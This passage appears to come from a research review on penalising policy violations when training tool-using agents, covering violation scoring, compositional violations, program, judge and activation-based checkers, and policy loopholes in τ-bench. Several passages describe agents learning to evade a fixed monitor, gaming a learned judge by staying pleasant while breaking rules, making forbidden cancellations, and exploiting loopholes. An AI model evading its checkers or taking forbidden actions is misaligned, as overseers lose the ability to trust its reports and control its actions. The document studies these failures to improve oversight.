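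Unlike the count v in r = u − λv, this score falls by the same amount whether the agent breaks a constraint once or five times, and adding constraints that the agent always satisfies reduces the effect of every other violation. An agent that refuses everything scores a perfect 1, because a rule of the form "if the agent does this, then..." holds whenever the agent doesn't do it. Elkoussy and Perez avoid this problem in their own benchmark by including constraints on which calls the agent must make and how often.

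They also avoid most of the difficulties of translating a policy into rules. Their tasks use artificial tools that do integer arithmetic, and a program derives each task's constraints from a correct solution. Constraints on the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the weight. Constraints on computed values count for less, so that one arithmetic slip doesn't ruin the score of an agent that followed the procedure. A small model trained with this score improved on procedures it had not practised.

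### Violations that no single step reveals

When a rule concerns a total or a history, every step can pass its own check while the whole sequence breaks the rule. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types of such violation. Its examples are constructed, mostly from commercial insurance, so they don't show how common the problem is.

The simplest case is a violation of a cumulative limit. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to 100 dollars at a time without approval and up to 250 dollars a day. If it makes three purchases of 90 dollars in a day, each is within the single-purchase limit, but the total is 270 dollars. A checker that keeps a running total would detect the violation. If the agent makes the purchases in three separate conversations, however, no single trajectory contains the total, so the checker also needs the account's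 history.

In threshold laundering, a rule is applied before the final figure is known. An insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than 250,000 dollars of losses in the past five years. The first document shows 210,000, so the account passes. A later one adds 75,000, and the insurer automatically quotes a price on an account with 285,000 dollars of losses. Neither applying the rule to the first document nor reading the second was a mistake, so it is hard to say which action to penalise. The remedy is to apply the rule again to the final figure. A customer's confirmation can become outdated in the same way, if the customer agrees to one price and the agent then books at another.

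Authority creep affects who gets to decide. In Kurady and colleagues' example, an account with three or more material exceptions must go to a more senior person, and the account starts with four. One step finds that two addresses are the same property, another removes a duplicate loss, and a third classes a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. That leaves one exception, so nobody senior sees the account. Kurady and colleagues propose that the checker recount the exceptions from the original evidence. They also hold that correcting a plain error is harmless and that only judgement calls count as authority creep. By that standard their example is weak, because the address and the duplicate look like plain errors, and correcting those two alone leaves two exceptions, which is below the threshold.

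Context collapse happens when successive summaries lose facts that a decision depends on. Suppose a submission contains five facts that together call for a closer look, including a loss of 180,000 dollars that is still under investigation. Each step writes a reasonable summary for the next, but one omits "under investigation" and others omit whole facts. The reviewer receives a file with only one of the five facts and approves it. To detect this, a checker has to return to the original submission and determine what decision it supports, which can take nearly as much effort as making the decision without automation.

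### Clauses that resist compilation

Some clauses are hard for a program to check. "Be helpful" doesn't specify a tool or a moment when it applies, and nothing in the database would show that the agent had complied. "Reasonable" and "material" apply to something identifiable, such as a delay or a discrepancy, but someone has to interpret them. A second language model could do this, although Kurady and colleagues warn that two models with similar assumptions may confirm each other's misjudgements. A company can instead replace the word with a number, for instance by treating any discrepancy of up to five percent as immaterial. This makes the clause checkable but creates a new rule, which the company should approve before anyone trains an agent on it.

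Rules about what the agent writes are also difficult to check. NOMOS and ToolGuard cover only rules about tool calls, so neither covers the airline's ban on subjective recommendations. A list of forbidden phrases would catch "I recommend" but miss the remark that an itinerary "now makes more sense".

Other clauses convert only partly into checkable rules. The airline agent may transfer a customer to a human only if the request is outside what the agent can do. It is easy to attach this rule to calls to the transfer tool, but checking its condition requires considering everything else the agent could have tried. Compensation also has its own tool, but applying the rule against offering it unasked requires deciding whether a complaint about a delay counts as asking.

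A trainer can give clauses such as "be helpful" to a language-model judge or leave them out of the penalty. NOMOS compiles every clause into a reason to block a tool call. If the penalty omits "be helpful" and consists entirely of rules like these, only the outcome reward encourages the agent to make a call.

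## Detecting violations in a trajectory

To compute r = u − λv, a trainer needs a checker to supply a value of v for every trajectory. The checker can flag a compliant action (a false alarm) or pass a forbidden one (a missed violation). A training run produces thousands of trajectories, too many for people to review, so most of these errors enter the reward uncorrected.

Checkers come in three main kinds.

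| Checker | Input | Output | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that replays the tool calls | Calls, results and rules written as code | The rule broken and the call that broke it | Almost nothing | Repeats any mistake in a rule, and misses every clause without a rule |
| Language-model judge | The transcript, often with the policy text | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | A model call that grows with the transcript | Passes violations in conversations that end well, or flags too much |
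| Classifier | A text description of the case, or a model's internal activations | A category or a score | Small, after training or calibration | Fails on trajectories unlike its examples |

### Replaying the tool calls

A program goes through the finished trajectory one call at a time. At each write call, it rebuilds the facts available at that point from the user's messages and earlier tool results, then applies the rules. Yu defines v this way, as the number of calls the gate would have refused. The same trajectory always gets the same result, and each refusal is linked to a rule, so a person can see why a trajectory lost reward.

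The program has to use the facts as they were before the call. Suppose an agent changes the flight on a basic economy ticket and then upgrades the ticket to economy. A program that checked only the final database would find an economy ticket and pass the forbidden change.

A violation detector also has to read the log correctly. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault in the team's own script for labelling τ-bench trajectories. The script matched each tool call to its result by the call's ID, but most τ-bench trajectories use the same ID more than once, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results and missed violations. The team found the fault when they wrote every rule a second time from the policy text and compared the labels. Pairing each call with the result that follows it raised the violation count by one to seven for five of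 the seven simplest rules, and from 64 to 79 for a rule about spending.

An audit of the labels also found mistakes of interpretation. The script counted an order as changed when its ID only appeared in a customer's profile. It also treated JFK as an airport the customer had not named, although the customer had asked for New York. Such errors are easy to fix once someone notices them, but a training run does not reveal them.

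### How accurate are language-model judges?

A judge can assess clauses that are hard to write as code, such as the ban on subjective recommendations. Judges are also consistent, which can make them look more accurate than they are. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 episodes run in τ²-bench's airline and retail domains. When the judge assessed an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own score on only 56.2% of episodes.

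Part of that gap is harmless, since a judge and a database comparison measure different things. The judge's failure to catch forbidden write calls is more worrying. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a change the policy did not allow, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. Giving the judge the policy document or the full transcript did not help. A stronger judge model still passed 6 of the 11. With the policy document, it caught all 11 but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures.

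A simple check that used no model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task expected a write call with whether one occurred. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the check relies on the benchmark's answer key and tests for almost exactly this failure. It would miss a wrong change in a task that required some change. A trainer usually has such an answer key for training tasks, but the outcome reward already uses it.

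Other measurements of judges depend heavily on what the judge had to decide. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge matched human reviewers on 99.3% of individual criteria in one validation set, but on 91.7% of whole trajectories, where a single disagreement counts as a mismatch. Most disagreements were about interpretation. For example, the judge credited one agent with handling sensitive data safely because the agent had never opened it.

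For coding agents, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 instances. The judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. Agreement was lower on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because judging that required tracking every action through a long log.

Raw agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of three recent models, Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, to check 30 runs from the ClawsBench benchmark. The committee agreed with human annotators on 24 runs but found only one of the five violations they had identified. A checker that passed every run would have agreed on 25. Cohen's kappa between the committee and the annotators was 0.14, where 0 is the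 agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators had reached 0.52 with each other before they settled their differences, so these cases were not easy for people either.

Elkoussy and Perez found a similar pattern when they compared a judge with a program instead of with people. Both checked whether the tool results supported an agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was 0.09. The program accepted 20.9% of the answers, and the judge accepted 6.4%.

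Judges can also err heavily towards false alarms. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to play a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its rules. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules, and a checker that relied partly on a language model handled the other four, including explicit confirmation and the disclosure of internal pricing. When people and the judge labelled the same 207 cases, people found violations in 20% and the judge flagged 77%, with 121 false alarms and 4 missed violations.

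No single accuracy figure applies to all judges. Two of these judges missed most of the violations that people had found, and another flagged most of what people had judged compliant. A trainer has to measure the accuracy of the particular judge with the particular prompt and policy, and count missed violations and false alarms separately.

### Writing a trajectory down once

A shorter record might help if long logs cause some of these errors. Nagarajan and colleagues split the job between a writer and a reader, both using the same 12-billion-parameter model. The writer reads the trajectory once, without seeing any rule, and records what the agent did in a factual ledger. The reader receives only the ledger and one rule, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The ledger contains no judgements, so the team can reuse it for rules written later.

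They tried both a ledger with seven fixed sections, including the completed changes and the user's explicit constraints, and a chronological prose account of about 1,100 tokens (words or parts of words) that details every action. The prose account kept more of what the reader needed. In one example, the ledger combined ten purchases into one line and left out the amount that a spending rule depended on.

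The team tested artificial rules on a sample of 300 published τ-bench trajectories, from airline and retail agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seven rules each banned a single completed action, such as cancelling a reservation, and the team also wrote a version of each that didn't name any tools. Two more rules, including a ban on changing two or more orders, combined facts. The table shows AUC, the probability that a violating trajectory gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one. Chance is 0.5.

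| What the model read | Single action | Single action, reworded | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory, 12B model | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.823 |
| Full trajectory, 31B model | 0.929 | 0.829 | 0.905 |
| Prose ledger, 12B model | 0.938 | 0.920 | 0.825 |
| Identifiers extracted by a script, 12B model | 0.963 | 0.932 | 0.496 |

The ledger clearly helped the small model on rules about single actions but made no difference on rules that combined facts. The larger model did best on these combined rules because they require counting orders and adding up amounts. The script used the least compute and did best on single actions, but it had an unfair advantage. It could read the tool calls in the GPT-4o trajectories, which are half the set, while the text given to the other systems left them out. The 31B model's score on reworded rules is lower than it might have been because it gave all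 152 retail trajectories the lowest possible suspicion on one rule. Without that rule, the ledger's lead narrows to 0.911 against 0.884.

Checking seven rules took about 13,700 tokens with the prose ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 29,700 by rereading the trajectory. This saving depends on checking each rule separately. When the team put ten rules into one call in another test, rereading reached similar accuracy with a similar number of tokens. A trainer who knows the whole policy in advance could also check all the rules in one call, so ledgers are more useful for rechecking stored trajectories after a rule changes.

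Any fact the writer leaves out of the ledger is missing from every later check. In the phone company's tasks, customers operate their own phones, and the ledgers often failed to record who had acted. One rule banned the agent from switching on roaming. In 14 compliant trajectories, the ledger recorded that roaming was switched on but not that the customer had done it. The reader flagged 12 of these and none of the other 247 compliant trajectories. Ledgers also had an AUC 0.127 lower than full trajectories on rules about what a message said. This is a serious weakness for a penalty, because trainers most need a judge for those rules.

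### Classifiers on text and on activations

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) trained small language models as classifiers to decide whether an airline agent's next action should go ahead, wait for more evidence or be blocked. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found.

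The 3-billion-parameter classifier scored only 0.28 on the raw trajectory, which was about 2,100 tokens long, and 0.60 on a summary of about 185 tokens that listed the request, the evidence, the applicable rule and the type of action. Better tuning narrowed the gap to about 0.20. Most of the benefit came from the rule, since replacing it with a random one lowered the score to 0.32. A rule picked by an automatic search gave 0.58, although the search found the exact governing rule only 7% of the time. That result is uncertain because it rests on 85 test cases from 15 tasks, and even 0.60 is too low for a checker that decides rewards by itself.

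Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, test whether these numbers differ between compliant and violating replies. GPT-4o first writes example exchanges of both sorts, 100 for each category of policy. An open-weight model then processes them, and the detector records its activations at the last token. From the compliant examples, the detector calculates an average, μ, and a transformation, W, that rescales the activations so that compliant examples vary about equally in every direction. This step is called whitening. For a new exchange with activations x, the score is

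s = ‖W(x − μ)‖

which is the distance from typical compliant behaviour. A few examples held back from the first step, this time including violations, determine which layer of the model to use and how large a distance counts as a violation.

On DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations labelled for policy compliance, the detector reached an F1 of 86.0% with the best of five models and between 66.8% and 78.4% with the others. GPT-4o-mini as a judge scored 70.1%, and the best classifier fine-tuned for the task scored 73.1%. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the comparison doesn't show how the detector would fare against a current judge. The detector is much faster than the GPT-4o-mini judge, adding 0.03 to 0.05 seconds if the activations are already available, compared with 1.47 seconds for the judge.

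Real agent trajectories were harder to classify. Rachmil and colleagues tested the detector on 25 violating and 25 compliant trajectories from τ-bench. Its scores separated the two groups fairly well (AUC 0.87), but the threshold set on short written examples did not suit them, and GPT-4o-mini achieved a higher F1. The detector beat GPT-4o-mini only with an ideal threshold for these trajectories.

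Training would make this problem worse. Each update changes the agent's parameters and can shift its activations, so a threshold set before training may stop working. A trainer could avoid this by running the trajectories through a second, fixed model, which took just under a second per conversation in the tests. Either way, the detector returns only a distance, which doesn't identify the rule the agent broke or the call that broke it.

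### Why flags become less reliable as the agent improves

Suppose 5% of trajectories contain a violation, and a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the compliant ones. Out of 10,000 trajectories, it correctly flags 450 of the 500 with a violation and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 without one, so about 49% of its flags are correct.

Now suppose training works and violations fall to 1%. The checker catches 90 of the 100 that remain and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 compliant trajectories. Only 90 of 585 flags are right, or 15%. In general, if p is the share of trajectories with a violation, c the share of violations caught and f the false-alarm rate,

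share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The checker is as good as before, but the agent now breaks the rules less often. To keep 49% of its flags correct, the checker's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%.

The share of flags that are correct also varies by domain, because violation rates differ. In Im's runs without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes but only 0.8% of retail episodes. With the error rates assumed above, 81% of airline flags would be correct, compared with 13% of retail flags.

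Real checkers can do better or worse than these assumed rates. On DynaBench's rules about tool use, the activation-based detector missed 8% of violations and falsely flagged 16% of compliant conversations. If 5% of conversations contained a violation, 23% of its flags would be correct. On single-action rules for agents with hidden side tasks, the prose ledgers caught 78% of violations with a much lower false-alarm rate of 1.3% per rule. But false alarms accumulate across rules. With 16 rules, as in Yu's hand-written airline checker, a 1.3% rate per rule would flag about 19% of compliant trajectories if the errors were independent.

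A detector's errors often aren't independent, and they may not be random either. A program with a faulty rule can have a low overall false-alarm rate and still flag the same permitted action every time. An average rate would not reveal this, so a trainer also needs the rate for each rule and each kind of write call.

### Testing a checker before training

Yu recommends a test for such faults that needs few resources. The trainer lets the untrained agent attempt the training tasks without a gate, keeps the successful runs, and replays them through the checker. If the checker refuses a write call that the user asked for and the task required, the rule is probably wrong. Unlike the replay of recorded conversations in NOMOS, which checked individual rules for faults, this test is meant to find tasks that the agent cannot complete without a penalty.

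Yu's checker flagged 71 of 570 successful AgentDojo runs. In 26 of those 71 (37%), it had refused the write call that the user requested. In the training tasks, the refusals came from two rules and four tasks. The payment rule blocks a bill whose recipient appears only in a file. The other rule covers emails, calendar events and shared files, and refuses a call unless the user has named every recipient, participant and event title in it. Any agent asked to "invite the people on this list" would break this rule by complying.

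Yu did not repair the rules before training. The 26 runs were absent from the examples of good behaviour, so the agent had no correct example of those tasks to learn from. Since each refusal names its rule, repairing both rules would probably have taken little time.

The test can reveal false alarms only on tasks where the untrained agent sometimes succeeds. Someone also has to check the flagged runs, because a successful run can contain a real violation, as the other 45 did.

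It cannot find missed violations, and reading a random sample of unflagged trajectories to find them is impractical. If 1% of trajectories contain violations and the checker catches 90% of those, only about one unflagged trajectory in 940 would contain one. Creating violations on purpose is easier, for example by deleting the customer's confirmation from a compliant trajectory and seeing whether the checker flags it.

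Nagarajan and colleagues ran a similar test but changed the rule instead. They wrote two versions of a rule that had opposite correct verdicts for the same trajectory, such as a purchase limit one cent above or one cent below the amount spent. A judge that ignores the rule's wording and reacts to whether the trajectory looks suspicious would fail this test. The 12B model judged both versions correctly for 60% of pairs when it read the full trajectory and 88% when it read the prose ledger.

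### Should a learned judge supply the penalty?

A judge can cover clauses that programs leave out, such as those about tone, explanations and unasked-for advice. If the penalty is based only on programs, the agent can break these clauses without being penalised. But programs can sometimes check rules that seem to need a judge. After comparing their judge with people, Mishra and colleagues re-scored all of their results with programs alone, including the four rules they had at first thought needed judgement.

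The argument against using a learned judge is that training searches for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the judge scores wrongly. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a method that penalises individual actions, accepts only penalties that a fixed program can verify. Li and Shi write that a learned judge of compliance "simply moves the gaming problem into the judge itself", citing their Appendix B. They also point out that DeepSeek-R1's developers gave up on learned scores for intermediate reasoning steps because they considered such scores inevitably hackable. However, judging whether a customer said yes is a much narrower task than scoring progress in reasoning.

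There is only a little evidence from work closer to policy compliance. Nagarajan and colleagues cite work by Rudoler and colleagues in which agents trained against a fixed monitor learned to evade it. Mishra and colleagues report that training in the PROBE experiments over-optimised the judged part of the reward. Those experiments trained the simulated customer, which earned reward when the judge flagged a violation, so provoking false alarms could raise its reward. The effect on the main result was small. The trained customers exposed up to 60% of the 20 rules according to the original checkers and 55% according to programs alone.

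An agent under a penalty has the opposite incentive, because it gains when the judge misses a violation. Im's judge passed nearly every forbidden change, including at least one in a conversation that ended pleasantly. An agent trained against that judge could therefore learn to be pleasant while breaking the rule.

Programs have exploitable gaps too. For example, an agent can satisfy a rule that requires a lookup by making the lookup and ignoring the result. But a person can read the program, find the gap and close it, and nothing the agent writes will change how the program treats a given tool call. A judge's verdict depends on the conversation, much of which the agent writes. A program is therefore the better source of penalties for write calls wherever the clause can be expressed as code. A judge is easier to defend for narrow questions about what the agent told the customer, provided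 people keep labelling fresh samples during training. The judge's agreement with human labels on the untrained agent's conversations may not hold for the ones the agent learns to produce.

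## Ambiguous, incomplete and conflicting policies

A checker can apply its rule without error and still penalise an agent for defensible behaviour, because whoever wrote the rule had to decide what the policy means. For example, the basic economy rule sketched earlier allows a flight change after an upgrade because it tests the latest cabin. A rule that tested the original cabin would count the same change as a violation. Comparing the two rules' false-alarm rates would not show which is correct, because the airline's policy leaves open whether the change is compliant.

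Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, defines a policy loophole as a place where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the written text alone. An agent can run into a loophole while honestly trying to follow the rules, although the name suggests trickery. Cao reviewed the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench and sorted the loopholes into five types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example from the airline |
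|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy doesn't mention the situation at all | The agent may not change a basic economy flight. May it cancel the ticket and book the new flight separately? |
| Silence on an edge case | A clause covers the subject but leaves out a boundary case | The customer pays any price difference. If the difference is zero, does the agent still need a payment method? |
| Conflicting clauses | Two rules, each clear, give contradictory guidance | Travel insurance is a ground for cancelling in one place and a way to get a refund in another. May an uninsured customer cancel without a refund? |
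| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on a concept that the policy never defines | The agent transfers requests it cannot handle. Does that include requests it could carry out but must refuse? |
| Unclear combination | Each rule is clear alone, but the policy doesn't settle whether the agent may apply them in sequence | May the agent upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight? |

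The types overlap. Cancelling and rebooking, for instance, also combines two actions that the policy allows separately. The 17 loopholes that Cao counts belong to only four of the five types. The fifth, conflicting clauses, had one candidate, the insurance example, but Cao excluded it because no reading of the policy supports the answer key for the task that depends on it. Ten of the 17 are scope gaps or silences, so most of the loopholes in these two documents come from something the drafters left out.

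### Upgrade first, then change the flight

Suppose the customer with the basic economy ticket has paid to upgrade to economy and asks again for the later flight. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and it lets customers with any reservation "change cabin without changing the flights".

On the permissive reading, the ban applies to tickets that are in basic economy when the agent makes the call. The upgrade turns this one into an economy ticket, and the policy allows flight changes on economy tickets. The phrase "without changing the flights" only means that a customer can change cabin and keep the same flights.

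On the restrictive reading, "basic economy" describes what the customer originally bought, so the restriction stays with the booking, and the phrase about not changing the flights is a condition on the upgrade. Otherwise the ban would amount to "no changes until the customer pays for an upgrade", which the drafter could easily have written instead.

Cao points out that the condition, even if it is one, doesn't rule out the sequence. The first call changes only the cabin, and by the second call the ticket is no longer basic economy. The restrictive reading therefore assumes that an upgraded ticket still counts as its original class, which isn't in the policy. That gives the permissive reading a slight edge on the wording. Beyond the wording, only the airline can say whether it wants its agent to offer this route. The same doubt affects cancellations, where more money may be at stake. Customers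 can cancel business tickets under the policy, but it is unclear whether this includes a ticket they upgraded to business a minute ago.

Two of the benchmark's airline tasks involve this loophole, and their original answer keys conflict. In task 32, a customer wants to replace a connecting itinerary with a nonstop flight and will pay for economy if the agent explains that the ticket is basic economy. In the answer key, the agent upgrades the cabin with one call and changes the flight with a second. In task 45, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund, then a later flight, then insurance. In that answer key, the agent looks up the reservation and refuses all three requests.

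Cao ran three models on both tasks, four times each. In task 32, where only one of the 12 runs passed, all three models worked out the upgrade-then-change route from the policy. GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 treated the upgrade as making the change permissible, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking concluded that the restriction still applied after an upgrade and declined. Yet in one run of task 45, Kimi told the customer that an upgrade might be "a path forward" and attempted the same sequence. GPT-5 also took this route in one run of task 45, and both of those runs failed.

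The order of the calls matters even on the permissive reading. In task 32, each model once changed the cabin and the flights in a single call, and those runs scored zero. The ticket was still basic economy at the time of that call, so the rule sketched earlier would have flagged it too.

More capable models also find policy loopholes. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) cite an account by Grace and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.5 used one to resolve an airline task in τ²-bench. They describe the result as technically valid but unintended.

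### How much loopholes affected scores

Cao's audit had two stages. Cao first examined each clause without looking at any runs, checking whether the clause covered the scenario, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses and relied on unstated assumptions. Cao then examined tasks that agents had failed, and counted a task as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous or did not address the situation, and a competent human could have made the same decision.

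The same three models each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four times, for 1,968 runs in total. The first stage found 15 loopholes in the airline's policy and 2 in the shop's. The second stage confirmed 5 of the airline loopholes, which affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven affected airline tasks | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 37% |
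| Other 43 airline tasks | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% | 51% |

Agents were also less consistent on the affected tasks. For each model and task, Cao computed the variance of the four results, which is 0 if all four agree and at most 0.25, when two pass and two fail. The average variance was 1.62 times as high on the affected tasks (0.110) as on the others (0.068).

Cao argues that the affected tasks can't simply be harder, since that would lower the strongest model's score least, and the strongest model, GPT-5, had the largest drop. Removing these tasks would widen GPT-5's lead over Kimi across the airline tasks from 12.5 to 16.2 points. But some of the failures behind these figures had nothing to do with loopholes. At least six Kimi runs ended in repeated tool errors, and in all three of Mistral's failures on task 45, the agent stated a restriction correctly and then broke it.

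The gap in average success also depends entirely on two compensation tasks. In tasks 2 and 27, a customer complains about a delayed flight. Under the policy, if the customer wants to change or cancel, the agent may offer a certificate worth 50 dollars per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Read strictly, a customer who keeps the booking gets no certificate, but the wording could also just describe the usual order of events, in which case the agent may compensate the customer anyway. The answer keys follow the lenient reading, and only 1 of the 24 runs passed.

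An agent that follows the policy carefully can fail because of this. In a GPT-5 run of task 27, the agent decided that a flight change was necessary, changed the customer's flights, and then issued a certificate for 150 dollars, the amount in the key. The run scored zero because the expected database contained no flight change. Other runs failed because the agent withheld the certificate, even though the policy says only that the agent "can" offer one, so withholding it breaks no rule on either reading.

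Without these two tasks, agents passed 30 of the remaining 60 runs on affected tasks, or 50%, about the same as on unaffected tasks. GPT-5 still did worse on affected tasks than on unaffected ones, at 45%, while Kimi and Mistral did better. The variance, however, rises to 0.142. The audit is therefore better evidence that loopholes make scores erratic than that they lower them. This fits Cao's explanation that an agent's success on such a task depends on whether it happens to share the annotator's reading.

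Even the difference in variance may be partly due to how Cao chose the tasks. The second stage included only tasks that at least one run had failed, while the comparison group includes any tasks that every run passed, which have no variance.

### Why the shop's tasks escaped

The shop's policy is also unclear in places. It allows the agent to call the tools for changing or exchanging an order only once per order, but doesn't specify whether a failed call counts. It also doesn't say whether a customer can return an order after changing the items in it. Neither ambiguity affected a score, because once the agent changes an order, its status is no longer "pending" and the tools reject any further write call that requires that status.

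The airline's software is much more permissive than the shop's. Cao counted 18 validation checks in the airline's tools and 32 in the shop's. A reservation stays open to further changes after most write calls, so an agent can upgrade and then change it, or cancel and then rebook. The airline's rules are also more complicated, with four alternative grounds for cancellation and compensation that depends on the customer's status, insurance and cabin. The shop's rules depend mostly on whether an order is pending or delivered.

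Cao hypothesises that complicated policies are hard to build into software, which leaves the agent to enforce them. This fits both the shop and the airline, but the airline has the more complicated policy and the more permissive tools, so comparing the two companies can't separate the effects of policy and tools. The software protects only the outcome reward. If a checker counts attempted calls in the log, someone must still decide whether a second attempt breaks the shop's once-per-order rule.

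### Repairing the tasks but not the policy

The later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. If the two reviews had been unrelated, all seven would have been among the changed tasks about 1.6% of the time. The maintainers listed four of the seven under the heading of preventing policy loopholes. They attributed the other three to incorrect expected actions or ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer.

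The wording of both policies is unchanged. In task 32, the customer now asks for the upgrade first and then separately asks for the flight change. In task 45, the customer refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Cao describes the two tasks as opposite answers to the same clause, with upgrading before changing the flight correct in one and wrong in the other.

"Opposite" describes the original tasks better than the revised ones. Upgrading a customer who has refused an upgrade is wrong on both readings of the clause, so the revised task 45 no longer tests it. Cao's proposed wording, which would let the agent upgrade for this purpose only if the customer explicitly asks, is consistent with both revised tasks. However, the policy itself is still ambiguous. If a trainer writes a new task in which the customer neither requests nor refuses the upgrade, the policy doesn't determine the correct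 answer.

The revision reversed the answer on compensation. The customers in tasks 2 and 27 now don't want to change or cancel, and the answer keys no longer include a certificate. An agent that read the clause strictly and so withheld the certificate would fail the old tasks but pass the new ones.

Task 29 had a similar reversal. The customer wants to fly from Detroit to New York's JFK airport instead of LaGuardia, and the policy forbids changing a reservation's destination. The original key expected the agent to change the flights, which makes sense only if "destination" means the city. The revised key expects the agent to cancel and rebook.

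The audit's overlap with the benchmark's own revision is some reassurance, but the audit otherwise rests on one person's judgement. Cao used AI tools to suggest ambiguous clauses and made every classification alone. The decision rules are published, but no second auditor has applied them, so it is unknown how often two people would agree that a clause is ambiguous. The audit also covers only two policies from one benchmark, both written for simulated companies. Seven tasks are affected, but most of the loopholes found never come up in the benchmark's tasks, so this count is weak evidence of how often real customers would run into them.

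### Ambiguous rule, wrong answer key or misreading?

An agent's action can differ from the expected one for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response. If no reading of the policy allows the expected action, the answer key is wrong. If one reading allows the expected action and another allows what the agent did, the rule is ambiguous. If some reading allows the expected action but none allows what the agent did, the agent made a mistake.

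Cao's cases include a wrong answer key, an ambiguous task and a clear mistake by the agent. The answer key for task 7 is wrong because it expects the agent to change a basic economy reservation and to cancel bookings that meet none of the four grounds for cancellation. Task 32 is ambiguous for the reasons above. In task 2, Mistral's agent clearly erred by issuing 200 dollars instead of 50. It applied the rate for cancelled flights to a delay and counted the passengers on the wrong reservation. The clause was ambiguous about whether to compensate at all, but no reading supports 200 dollars.

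Only the last case gives a trainer a clear reason to penalise the agent, but the cases can be hard to tell apart. Cao treats the compensation clause as ambiguous, yet the clause mentions changing or cancelling twice, first as what the customer wants and then as what the agent has done before offering the certificate. Someone who finds the strict reading clearly correct would call this a wrong answer key. The benchmark's maintainers came close to that view, classing both compensation tasks as having an incorrect action.

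Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) automated part of this sorting in *AppSci-Bench*, which tests how well AI models build agents for businesses. They checked whether the benchmark's correct answers follow from the policies that the builders receive. A model listed the rules in each policy with a verbatim quotation for each, and the team checked the quotations against the source. A judge model then read the rules, the facts of a case and the correct answer, and decided whether the answer followed from the rules, contradicted them, or concerned something they did not cover.

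The judge also named the rules that the label depended on. The team removed those rules and asked the judge again, for up to three rounds. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen rules instead. A label probably depends on the policy if it follows from the full list, no longer follows without the named rules, and still follows without the random ones.

| Task | Cases | Label follows from the policy |
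|---|---|---|
| Flagging faulty supplier invoices | 60 | 59 (98%) |
| Summarising customer calls | 50 | 34 (68%) |
| Finding policy violations in contracts | 50 | 28 (56%) |

The contract labels came from an existing dataset whose definitions are broader than the policy's. An agent that applied the policy exactly would therefore disagree with some labels, and a penalty based on those labels would punish it for following the policy.

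Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 22 failures among the contracts may come from errors in the extracted rules or by the judge, rather than gaps in the policy. The judge could also miss real gaps, because it sees the label and may find a justification for it. The team didn't check its airline and banking tasks.

More importantly, the test detects only labels that the policy doesn't support. If a clause is ambiguous, a label based on any defensible reading should pass. To detect the ambiguity, the judge would also have to consider whether the same rules support a different label. The 98% for invoices therefore doesn't show that the invoice policy has only one reading.

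### A real returns policy

DRIP-R uses Amazon's public returns policy, whereas the airline's policy was written for a test. Borkakoty and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search Amazon's policy for ambiguities, which two people then verified. Many involve vague terms. For example, most products must be returned in "original or unused condition", which the policy doesn't define. In one scenario, a customer wants to return headphones after testing them for about two hours, a wall adapter after using it once, and a laptop cover still in its packaging.

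The team wrote 40 such tasks and combined each with 10 simulated customers, for 400 scenarios. Four models acted as the agent. Each case had seven possible outcomes, including a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal, a replacement and a transfer to a human, and none was designated as correct.

All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Repeated runs of the same model often disagreed too. When the team ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios, the agreement rate between two runs ranged from 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. By the same measure, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 agreed with each other 21.1% of the time. Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, whose replies also changed from run to run.

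These figures are useful for showing how widely agents diverge on ambiguous cases, but they don't show how often a returns policy is unclear in practice, because the team selected for disagreement. From 60 shortlisted tasks, it kept the 35 on which repeated runs of one model had produced different outcomes, plus 5 on which they had not.

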